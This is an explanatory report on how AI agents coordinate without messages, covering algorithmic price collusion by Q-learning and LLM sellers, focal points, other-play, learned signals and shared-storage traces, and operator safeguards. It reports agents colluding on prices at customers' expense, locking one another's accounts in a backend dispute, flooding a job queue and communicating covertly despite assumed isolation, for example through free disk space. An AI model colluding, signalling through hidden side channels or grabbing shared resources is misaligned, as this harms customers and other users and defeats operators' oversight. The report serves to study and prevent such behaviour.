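Gerlach (2006) analysed a related case in which competing sellers receive private signals about demand. When demand is low, the sellers can divide the market between them over time instead of exchanging messages, but when demand is high, messages still help them coordinate prices and avoid price wars.

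### Sellers that learned to punish

These equilibria might be too intricate for agents to find by themselves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can find one. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation. After every round, it updates one entry:

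new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the next situation)

where *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old.

Two sellers chose among 15 prices each round and remembered only the previous round's two prices. Each therefore had a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. They chose at random at first and experimented less over time. They couldn't exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

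Calvano and colleagues measured success by how much of the possible extra profit the sellers earned, with *π* as their average profit:

Δ = (*π* − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. In the setting examined most closely, it was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four.

High prices alone don't establish collusion, because a poor learner might fail to discover that cutting its price is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in response, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first lost money overall. When the researchers removed the sellers' memory or made them ignore the future, prices fell close to the competitive level, as the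 theory predicts.

The sellers never learned grim trigger, the strategy of punishing a single price cut forever. Each seller was still trying random prices while it learned, so grim trigger would have locked both into a price war. A mistaken flood has the same effect on agents that read a faulty log, and in both cases the remedy was to punish for a limited time.

In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Calvano and colleagues later found similar behaviour in a setting closer to Green and Porter's, where two Q-learning firms chose quantities and demand varied at random.

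### Whether sellers would have time to learn

The main objection to these results is that learning takes too long. At typical settings, the sellers needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy, which would take 97 years if they changed prices every hour. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) adds that a firm would lose money while its program experimented, and would often go bankrupt or change leadership before the program finished learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

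Calvano and colleagues anticipated the first point and replied that profits start to rise long before learning ends, that firms could train their programs in simulation, and that better algorithms would learn faster. To test how well training carries over, they paired each trained seller with a new partner. Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the sellers had learned worked only with the original partner. The new pairs then rebuilt much of their extra profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but at one price an hour this would still take years.

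Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested the claim about better algorithms with programs that used neural networks, which let them apply what they learned about one price to nearby prices. The programs could settle on high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or about six years if prices are set hourly. But they learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable in only 36% of simulations, so the results weaken the objection but don't fully answer it.

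Frick also discusses evidence from German petrol stations, which change prices about once an hour. When nearby competitors adopted pricing software, their average margins rose by almost a third, while a station that adopted it alone saw no significant change. The increase took about two years, much less time than simulated Q-learners would need. This pattern is consistent with programs responding to one another, but firms rarely disclose their pricing software, so the stations may have used something quite different from Q-learning.

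### Language-model sellers

LLM agents have already read about price wars, so they don't have to discover them by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that LLM sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Concern about price wars contributed to the high prices, and small, innocent-looking changes in the prompt's wording affected how high they rose. Neves and Bussmann reported a similar result in *Stanford Computational Antitrust*, also from simulations with two LLM sellers. LLM firms can also divide up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms with a lasting memory specialised in different goods, although they couldn't message one another.

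Researchers often call such results autonomous algorithmic collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines it as any outcome above competitive levels that learning or AI-based programs produce without human design. This standard is looser than the one Calvano and colleagues applied because it doesn't require a punishment for price cuts.

Most of these experiments also pair identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. This is because both sellers have to meet the grim-trigger condition, and the less patient one may not.

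Huang and colleagues ran a small test with three sellers whose goods cost 10 each to supply. In each of ten rounds, the seller with the lowest price made the whole sale, and tied sellers split it. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or above. One of five runs was collusive with a basic prompt, and none of five was collusive when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns. When the prompt combined that advice with a patient, reward-seeking persona, three of five runs were collusive.

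Huang and colleagues suggest that strategies and personas affect the risk of collusion, but five runs per prompt are too few to establish this. If persona had no effect and three of the ten runs with long-term advice were collusive, all three would have the same prompt one time in six by chance. They also describe the result as collusion without explicit coordination channels, yet every seller could broadcast a message in each round. The test therefore provides little evidence about sellers that can't communicate.

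Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, with and without a direct channel between them. Each agent had the same wholesale price and the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private back-channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny using a public board that listed every seller's price.

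A public board makes undercutting less attractive because rivals see it at once. Suppose *n* sellers with identical goods split the profit equally, and a seller that cuts its price slightly takes all of it until the others notice, after which nobody earns anything. If they notice after *k* rounds, cutting doesn't pay when

*δ*^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

If sellers notice immediately, three need a *δ* of at least 0.67 and eight need at least 0.875. Eight sellers that take five rounds to notice need at least 0.974.

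Anthropic calls the price matching collusion, but identical prices alone don't prove it. Fierce competition also makes prices equal, at or just above cost, and copies of one model may choose the same price independently. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how far prices stayed above the wholesale price and what happened when a seller undercut the rest. Anthropic doesn't report either of these for the agents without a channel, or say how many games it ran.

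### Individual actions and totals

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) varied what agents could see of one another's actions. The agents ran on Gemini Pro in separate sessions, so they couldn't exchange messages or read one another's reasoning.

In the bidding game, two agents each pay their bid and get a share of a resource in proportion to that bid. The whole resource is worth 2 to either agent. In the one-round equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and is left with 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but is left with 0.9. Over repeated runs, the agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint payoff.

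In the quantity game, an agent that chooses amount *x* earns *x* × (15 − total). Two agents began at the one-round equilibrium of 5 each, which earns each 25. One dropped to 4 in the second round, although this lowered its own payoff to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The other followed, and by the fifth round both had settled on 3.75, which maximizes their combined payoff and earns each about 28.1.

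When Yao and colleagues made one agent raise its amount to 5.6, the other retaliated by raising its own to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the researchers made the first agent cut back sharply. Cooperation weakened as the known end approached. One agent moved up to 4.5 in the ninth of ten rounds, and in the last round the agents played in their own interest. Reasoning backward from the last round to the first would have ended cooperation from the start, so the agents followed this reasoning back only a few rounds.

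Groups of more than two agents also learned to cooperate when each could see what each of the others had done. When they saw only the total, they acted somewhat erratically and didn't come close to the best joint payoff. Yet an agent can calculate its own payoff from the total and, if there is no random noise, can also tell that someone has deviated. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on a notion of fairness rather than on payoffs alone.

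Another explanation is that agents can't tell from a total who deviated, so any punishment also harms agents that cooperated. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, partly because agents that saw only totals also didn't know how many others were playing. Their reasoning shows that this kept them from estimating the joint payoff.

The prompt matters even more for interpreting these results. In the bidding game, Yao and colleagues told agents to establish "a low-bid cooperation state", signal this with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. The agents were therefore carrying out a strategy that resembled tit-for-tat, not inventing one. When told to maximise their profit in the current round only, they moved to the one-round equilibrium. When simply told to maximise total profit over several rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where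 they had started. The experiment shows that LLM agents can sustain cooperation by watching one another when the prompt recommends it, but it's much weaker evidence that they would cooperate unprompted.

### Who pays for the cooperation

Yao and colleagues measure success by the bidders' combined payoff, which leaves out the operator that collects the bids. Two identical bidders each get half the resource whether they bid 0.5 or 0.1. If they cooperate at 0.1, they gain 0.8 in total, all of it from the operator, which collects 0.2 instead of 1.

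Cooperation between sellers harms their customers in the same way. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the goods cost sellers 1, and competing sellers would charge about 1.47. Among pairs that settled on a single shared price, the most common was 1.78, so their customers paid about 21% more. An earlier summary of Fish and colleagues' results, in the American Economic Association's *AI-Driven Market Dynamics* (2025), describes the LLM sellers as colluding "to the detriment of consumers". Letting agents talk might reduce waste on a shared server, but among sellers it might increase the harm to customers.

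Agents that hold back from using up the hourly quota may harm nobody, since they leave more of the service for other users. But agents can use the same strategy to collude at others' expense, so we can't tell whether the result is desirable just by observing that they cooperate.

Competition law usually targets explicit agreements, so it is hard to apply to sellers that cooperate silently. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes the American *Topkins* case, in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. Sellers that learn to match prices by watching a public board make no such agreement. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead obtain the pricing programs and test them in simulated markets. One test would be to force a price cut and watch for retaliation, but *Learning to Charge More* warns that this can miss programs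 that keep prices high without punishing anyone.

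## Coordination between agents with no shared language or history

Agents that meet only once cannot correct their choices over repeated rounds, as sellers watching a public price board can. Agents without a shared language would not understand each other's messages even if every message arrived. Such agents may still achieve tacit coordination, which means choosing matching or complementary actions without exchanging messages.

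### Focal points

Suppose two agents each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they name the same one. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers, 100 win, so random guessing works 1% of the time. Every winning pair is a Nash equilibrium with the same payoff, so the payoffs don't favour any number. People do much better than random because many choose 1, 50 or 100. If both players picked one of those three at random, they would match a third of the time.

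A focal point, in Schelling's term, is an option that agents expect one another to choose because it stands out. In one example, two people lose each other in New York City and each has to work out where the other will go. Going to a favourite café only helps if the other person would think of it too. Similarly, two agents on a shared server that need to use the same log format could both pick the one listed first in the system's manual, even though the order of the list doesn't affect their payoffs.

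However, both agents have to notice the same thing. If one picks 50 because it is near the middle and the other picks 100 because it is the largest, they lose even though both choices are sensible.

### How language models compare with people

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. Each of the 28 questions offers a short list, such as five times of the week. In one version, players pick an option. In another, they guess what a partner picked. In the third, they and a partner win points only if they choose the same option. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

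The score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options:

score = *m* × Σ_j *n*_j(*n*_j − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *m* is the number of options, *n* is the number of answers and *n*_j is the number of answers for option *j*. With five options, random answers score about 1 and unanimous answers score 5.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
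| Amsterdam, free pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When trying to match, the models did about as well as people or better, but they weren't necessarily better at coordinating. People raised their score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they had a reason to match, while the models' scores rose by at most 0.29. The models already showed most of their agreement when each was choosing for itself. The comparison is also between different people and repeated runs of a few models, and two answers from one model are more like one person answering twice than like answers from two strangers.

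Aharon and colleagues report that people clearly outperformed the models in Nottingham. The scores for separate model families don't show such a gap, so part of the gap probably comes from pooling models that agree within a family but not across families.

The models' largest failures came on questions where the answer depends on ordinary human preferences. Offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Among the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people tended to pick 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

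Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. The experimenters had shuffled the list so that the players saw different orders, which made the first option a poor focal point.

Prompts could raise the models' scores without making their choices more like people's. One question offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly matched on Florida. When a prompt told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their score of 2.86 nearly equalled the human score of 2.88, but a model and a person would usually have chosen different places.

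Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. The mixed group's matching score was lower than that of people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The gap shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham when the researchers told the model in the prompt that it and its partner came from that city.

Another test, the Bargaining Table, gives the players partly opposed interests. Two players sit on a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks of different values. Each separately assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With five disks, there are 32 ways to agree completely, and each player would prefer a different one. Pairs of people earned a total of 51.5 points, pairs of a person and an LLM earned 60.8, and pairs of a person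 and a program that gave each disk to the nearer player earned 65.6. Distance doesn't affect a disk's value, but it gives both players the same simple way to divide the disks.

Aharon and colleagues also had models use a map to guess where searchers had found 65 missing hikers. A prompt about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall, but by 170 metres (from 2,580 to 2,410) in the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 classed as ending near a notable feature. This is weak evidence about coordination. GPT-5.5 saw the true location when it sorted the cases, so a prompt that steers guesses towards notable features would naturally do better in that group. A lost hiker also may not be trying to match anyone's guess.

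### Shared training as a substitute for a message

Two copies of a model can make matching choices without communicating because the same training gave them the same tendencies. Suppose a model picks format 1 in 80% of runs and format 2 in the rest. Two copies will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, compared with 50% if each chose at random with equal odds. If each also knows that its partner is a copy, both can always choose the format the model favours, and they will always match.

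Agents from different model families may have opposite preferences. If one picks format 1 in 80% of runs and the other picks format 2 in 80%, they match only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), compared with 50% if each tossed a coin. Neither agent can discover this by examining its own preferences, because they would look the same to it if its partner were a copy.

Shared training also can't give agents information about events that happen after it. It may help two copies of a model choose the same meeting place, but the invoice agent can't learn from it that the disk began to fail tonight.

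*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model, which were told they were playing with each other, in games played once without messages. In most kinds of two-player game, commercial models and several open ones scored above the Nash equilibrium benchmark. Open models fell below it when the players had to choose different actions, or when they had to choose the same action but each preferred a different one. Coordination was far less reliable in teams, and larger models weren't consistently better.

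In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) distinguished the similarity that models start with from the adjustments they make when matching is rewarded, and found both. The models matched extremely well but were worse than people at staying different when difference was rewarded. The same weakness caused the crowding on server A.

Evidence on mixed model families is less encouraging. In Madmoun and Lahlou's silent stag hunts, groups built from two families cooperated far more often than groups built from four. The games don't isolate the effect of shared training, since one cautious model can make a four-player hunt fail. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites a more direct test, in which Hayler and colleagues (2026) paired agents with unfamiliar partners in simple games. Frontier models coordinated well with copies of themselves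 but poorly with other models.

### Private habits and other-play

Reinforcement learning agents develop conventions with the partners they train with. In self-play, one learning program controls every player and improves their strategies together, so it can settle on any convention that scores well, however arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from the card game Hanabi, where a hint about blue cards can come to mean "play your leftmost card", which a new partner would have no way of knowing.

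Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) defined this coordination problem precisely in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In their setup, several designers build agents separately and can agree in advance on how to train them, but not on what the agents should do. The agents must then work with unfamiliar partners the first time they meet, which is what "zero-shot" means.

In the paper's main example, two players each pull one of ten levers, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so strangers match one time in ten and average 0.1 points. The paper then lowers the reward for matching on one of the levers to 0.9 points.

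Agents trained together through self-play avoid that lever because they can settle on any of the other nine and earn 1 every time. A separately trained partner has probably settled on a different one, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine and earn an average of 0.11.

Before each round of training, other-play randomly relabels whatever could be swapped without changing the game. The nine full-value levers are interchangeable, so lever 3 for one player may be lever 7 for its partner. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" now earns 0.11 on average even in training. The 0.9 lever is unique, so relabelling doesn't affect it, and a pair that pulls it always earns 0.9. Separately trained agents therefore all learn to pull it.

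In symbols, where self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest joint reward *J*(π₁, π₂), other-play maximises

average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

where each φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, the odd lever is worth choosing even if it pays as little as 0.12, because agents that can't agree on one of the other nine average only 0.11. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better with a different training method, provided that nothing but the rules and payoffs tells the options apart. People in the same position could use a scratch on one of the levers as a focal point, but other-play deliberately ignores such marks.

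Hu and colleagues then turned to Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give limited hints about colour or rank. The team plays cards to build five coloured stacks, for at most 25 points. Swapping the colours doesn't change the rules, so other-play shuffled them during training. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and paired them up.

| Training | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
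|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play agents went from nearly perfect games to almost no points when they changed partners. Other-play recovered much of the loss. Teaching agents to predict which of their own cards were playable helped more, even without other-play, apparently because the agents relied more on what the hints literally revealed. In a small trial with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

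Other-play shuffles the colours during training, which can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that such agents also tend to use rank hints to mean "play this card". Other-play doesn't remove this convention either, because ranks aren't interchangeable, since a 1 must be played before a 2. The same paper returned to k-level reasoning, in which agents learn by responding to simpler versions of themselves. Hu and colleagues had tried this approach without success.

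Other-play also needs a designer to list which parts of the game are interchangeable. That is easy for Hanabi's colours but much harder for a server's files, permissions and running processes.

### How a signal gets its meaning

Agents that interact repeatedly can develop their own code. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game in which signals can acquire meaning without prior agreement.

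Suppose the disk is equally likely to be sound or failing, and only the index agent can tell which. It can send X or Y, neither of which means anything yet. The invoice agent then stays on the disk or moves off it. Each agent gets 1 point if the invoice agent stays on a sound disk or moves off a failing one, and 0 otherwise.

The index agent has four possible rules, because it can send X or Y in each of the two states. The invoice agent also has four, because it can stay or move after each signal. Of the 16 combinations, two always succeed. In one, X means "failing" and Y means "sound", and in the other the meanings are reversed. Two combinations always fail, because the agents use opposite codes. The remaining 12 succeed half the time, because at least one agent does the same thing in every case.

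Signals can acquire meaning from a chance difference in how often an agent sends them. Suppose the index agent happens to send X on 60% of failing nights and 50% of sound ones. After an X, the chance that the disk is failing is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 55%, so the invoice agent does slightly better by moving. After a Y, the chance is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%, so it does better by staying. Once the invoice agent responds this way, the index agent gains by always sending X on failing nights and Y on sound ones.

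The same accident would have no effect if the disk failed on one night in ten. The chance of failure after an X would be only 12%, so the invoice agent would still stay, and the index agent would have no reason to send X more consistently. Moving would be the better choice only if X were more than nine times as likely on a night when the disk failed as on a night when it worked. Codes for rare emergencies are therefore unlikely to develop this way.

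A code also loses its value with strangers. In the original game, half of separately trained pairs would settle on each code. If they exchanged partners, half the new pairs would always succeed and half would always fail, giving the same average as silence. A small penalty for sending can help. If the only signal is a ping and failures are rare, pinging on failing nights incurs a lower total penalty than pinging on sound ones, and two strangers could both work this out. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) applies the idea behind other-play to learned messages by randomising the channel.

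### When learned signals carry no influence

The agents in Lewis's signaling games want the same outcome. When agents' interests diverge, a learned signal has the same weakness as cheap talk in an existing language. *Issues in Communication Game* notes that the receiver learns nothing from a signal if the sender wants the same response regardless of what it knows.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested how selfish and prosocial interests affect agents that have to learn a code from scratch. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knew only its own value for each item. Selfish agents were rewarded for the value of their own share, and prosocial agents for the combined value of both shares.

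Selfish agents achieved 77% of the best possible total in silence and 75% when they could exchange meaningless symbols. With the channel, they mostly repeated one symbol and took turns taking everything. Prosocial agents achieved 95% in silence and 99% with the channel, so most of their success came from their goal of increasing the total.

Selfish agents did learn to bargain when they could exchange proposed divisions directly. Unlike the symbols, these proposals had a fixed meaning and became binding if the other agent accepted, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

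Messages may appear informative without affecting anyone. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which a message reveals something about its sender, from positive listening, in which it changes what the receiver does. In the paper's experiments, agents could send a symbol before acting in games with randomly drawn payoffs. The symbols helped predict the sender's next action, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

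Lowe and colleagues then changed the symbols to see whether the receiver acted differently. In the smallest games, the symbol made almost no difference 89% of the time, and in the largest, 99.9%. The link between an agent's symbols and its own actions was just as strong when agents trained with scrambled messages, which carried no information. The link arose because each agent's neural network used the same internal layers to choose actions and symbols. When the researchers gave each task its own network, the link nearly disappeared. Messages that look meaningful are therefore poor evidence of coordination unless someone has also tested what happens when the messages change.

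Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing what other agents did. Each agent estimated how another would have behaved if the first had acted or signalled differently, and got a bonus when its choice made a difference. In Cleanup and another apple-gathering game, groups with this bonus collected more apples. Agents with an ordinary reward showed almost no coordination through their messages.

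One rewarded agent invented a signal without using a message channel. It moved only to fetch apples, while the others wandered about. A neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own view. The bonus gave this agent an incentive to be understood, which selfish agents normally lack. Jaques and colleagues warn that repeated meetings may also have kept the signals honest.

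### Traces in a shared environment

An agent's work can guide other agents even after the first agent has left. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term first used for termites, which continue building in response to what other termites have built. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) takes its general description from Francis Heylighen, who identified four parts: an agent that acts, a medium, a trace that persists in the medium, and a rule by which the trace leads to further action. For LLM agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as media. The truce notes in the disputed backend were left in such a medium, though they were written in ordinary language.

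*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* shows that two agents can coordinate through shared storage that each assumes is private. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which makes 34, and the second had to do the same for 659838, which makes 39. Each had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, without being given the other's number. Each saved its own sum, looked at the storage again, found an entry it hadn't written and used it. With GPT-6 Astra, both agents answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. When each agent's storage really was private, no pair succeeded.

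The prompt told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, agents read another agent's entry in one of 50 runs, because they looked only once, at the start, when the store was empty.

The agents also had less obvious things in common. Their instructions used the same names, C_A and C_B, for the two halves of the problem, so each knew what the other's entry meant. They ran on the same model, and neither could gain by saving a false number. An agent from another firm might have called its result "checksum", and a rival might have altered the entry.

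Even here, a trace could mislead. Two other agents, working on unrelated problems, both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second answer overwrote the first. When the first agent checked, it found 77 instead of its own 52. It could redo the sum and reject the entry, but an agent that couldn't check the result would not have had that protection.

Agents can build richer codes from traces. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs an episode in which agents coordinated on an outside wiki using labels such as "G4-STATE", which triggered particular kinds of follow-up. It also considers whether the agents acted alike because they ran on the same model and didn't need the labels. The private-storage test rules out that explanation for the arithmetic task, but the wiki record alone can't rule it out as cleanly.

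Agents can coordinate through traces alone when the work can wait, the trace lasts until another agent reads it, and that agent can interpret and trust it. In the arithmetic run, more than a minute passed before either agent read the other's result, and the delay did no harm. Traces can't help nine agents that must choose between two servers at the same moment, because the first trace appears only after all of them have chosen.

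## Design choices for deployed agents

Whoever runs the two servers can assign each of the nine agents to one of them in advance, so the agents need neither traces nor messages. Operators have many such measures, and most work even if the agents don't understand or trust one another. Each measure suits a particular failure. For example, a lock that stops two agents from overwriting a file doesn't stop too many agents from using the same server.

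### Removing the overlap

The most thorough measure is to isolate the agents so that they can't interfere with each other. The operator of the shared server could give the index agent and the invoice agent separate disks, separate accounts and a fixed amount of memory each. The two agents could then safely ignore each other and wouldn't need a communication channel.

Where agents must use the same system, narrow permissions can limit the damage. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of an agent that summarises documents, which may need to read one dataset but not to change records or query unrelated systems. In Anthropic's dispute over the backend, agents could lock one another's accounts because they had administrator rights. Narrower rights would have prevented the lockouts, although all three agents would still have needed to write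 to the same project.

A fixed division wastes capacity when needs vary. Suppose the disk holds 100 gigabytes, and each of two agents independently needs either 20 or 70 each night, with equal probability. If each agent has its own 50 gigabytes, each runs short on half of nights. If they share the disk, they run short only when both need 70, which happens on a quarter of nights.

The operator also has to find everything the agents share. Agents with separate disks may still use the same network connection, temporary folder or account with an outside service. *Back to the Future*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent with limited permissions may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or using forgotten credentials. It suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can reach.

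Operators need to verify that agents are isolated, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents have found ways to communicate when their developers assumed they couldn't. One test is to place a random string in one agent's workspace and search for it in everything the other agents can read. Finding the string proves that there is a leak, but failing to find it doesn't rule one out, because agents can also signal without copying text, for example by changing the amount of free disk space.

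### Two agents and one file

Suppose a settings file gives the index job 40 gigabytes of memory and the invoice job 20. Both agents have to edit the file, the index agent to raise its job's memory to 50 gigabytes and the invoice agent to raise its job's to 30. The server has enough memory for both increases.

Both agents read the file at two o'clock. Ten seconds later, the index agent saves a version with 50 and 20. Five seconds after that, the invoice agent, still working from the copy it read at two o'clock, saves a version with 40 and 30. This overwrites the index agent's change, and neither agent sees an error.

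A lock prevents this by giving one agent the sole right to edit the file until it releases the lock. The system must check that the file is free and record the new owner in a single step, or both agents could find the file free and claim it. The lock then works like the rule "the owner keeps it", without the double claims that cause fights.

If the index agent crashes while it holds the lock, the invoice agent waits forever. Engineers therefore often use a lease, which is a lock that expires. But an agent that seems to have crashed may only have paused, perhaps while waiting for a slow response from its model. The following sequence shows what can go wrong with a 60-second lease.

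| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | The index agent gets lease 7 and reads the file |
| 2:00:10 | The index agent stalls |
| 2:01:00 | Lease 7 expires, and the invoice agent gets lease 8 and reads the file |
| 2:01:10 | The invoice agent saves its change under lease 8 |
| 2:01:30 | The index agent resumes and tries to save its old copy under lease 7 |

The last step would erase the invoice agent's change. To prevent this, the system that stores the file can record the highest lease number it has received and reject any save under a lower one. The index agent then has to get a new lease and read the file again. Programmers call a number used this way a fencing token.

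The length of the lease is a compromise. If an agent renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds and then crashes, the others wait between 40 and 60 seconds. A shorter lease reduces the wait but takes the file away from healthy agents that think slowly. A background program could renew the lease for the agent, but it would also renew the lease of an agent stuck in a loop. The operator therefore needs to limit how long one agent's lease can be renewed.

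Locks can also leave agents stuck waiting for each other. If the index agent has locked the settings file and is waiting for the log, while the invoice agent has locked the log and is waiting for the settings file, neither can continue. Agents can avoid this without messages if they all take locks in the same order, such as alphabetically.

The storage system has to enforce a lock against every agent, because an agent with administrator rights may be able to delete the lock or write to the disk directly. Even an enforced lock can't reconcile incompatible goals. If the disputed backend had been locked, one agent could have finished its Rust version and released the lock, and the next agent could then have replaced it with a Go version.

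### Limits on use

Locks suit resources that only one agent should use at a time. When many agents can use a resource at once, an operator can instead set a quota, which limits how much each may take. If five agents share 20 units of computing power, the operator could limit each to 4, so none would gain by asking for 8.

The service itself should enforce the limit. Huang and colleagues found that warning agents not to collude, or telling them to behave fairly, was often not enough when they still gained from exploiting the others and nothing in the environment prevented it.

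A quota on a stock has to change with the stock. In the lake that holds 100 tons of fish, five fishers can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If disease reduces the stock to 80 tons and the quota stays at 10, the fishers take 50 tons and the remaining 30 grow back to 60. They take 50 again, and the remaining 10 grow back to only 20, so in the third month they can't fill their quotas. A quota of 8 tons each would have kept the stock at 80.

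Per-agent quotas also reward owners who run more agents. If a service divides 20 units equally among the agents that request them, an owner with one of five agents gets 4 units. If that owner starts four copies of its agent, it has five of nine agents and gets about 11 units. Per-owner quotas prevent this, provided the service can identify each agent's owner.

Selling exceptions to a quota can also let some agents crowd out others. Huang and colleagues describe a test in which agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay a fee for guaranteed priority. Agents could pay repeatedly to take the cheap time, leaving others with slower service and unfinished jobs.

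A limit on requests would have reduced the traffic to the job queue that agents flooded with 30 requests a second. Letting each agent submit its job once and keep its place in line would probably have been better, because agents would then gain nothing by asking again.

### Random waiting

When several agents try to use a service at the same moment, they may all fail, wait the same length of time and collide again. Randomised back-off prevents this by having each agent wait a random number of time slots, chosen from a range that doubles after every collision. Early Ethernet networks used this method to share a cable.

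Suppose two agents collide and each picks one of *n* slots. Whichever slot the first agent picks, the second has a 1/*n* chance of picking the same one.

| Slots to choose from | Chance of colliding again | Chance that all attempts so far have collided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The agents don't need to know how many others are waiting, because repeated collisions widen the range of slots automatically. If seven agents pick from eight slots, the chance that they all pick different ones is only about 2%, so they will usually have to widen the range further. A wider range means a longer wait. An agent that picks from two slots waits half a slot on average, and one that picks from eight waits three and a half.

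Back-off requires independent random choices. Copies of a model with its randomness turned off would pick the same slot every time, as they did with the balls on the table. An ordinary random-number generator is safer than asking the model to pick, but copies of one virtual machine need different starting values or they may generate the same sequence. Giving each agent a different number can also spread demand, although only some models used such numbers in the server experiment.

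An impatient agent can exploit back-off by always taking the first slot. If a patient agent picks one of eight slots at random, the impatient agent gets through immediately seven times in eight. Two impatient agents collide every time. This is close to the hawk-dove game, so back-off among rivals works only if the service makes agents wait.

Random waiting spreads demand over time without reducing it, so it can't protect a stock of fish or help when the server receives more jobs per hour than it can process.

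### Knowing whose process it is

The index agent can't contact the invoice agent's owner if it sees only an unfamiliar process. The process could carry a label identifying the agent, its owner, its task and a person to contact. In the backend dispute, such labels might have corrected the agents' assumption that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though Anthropic didn't test this.

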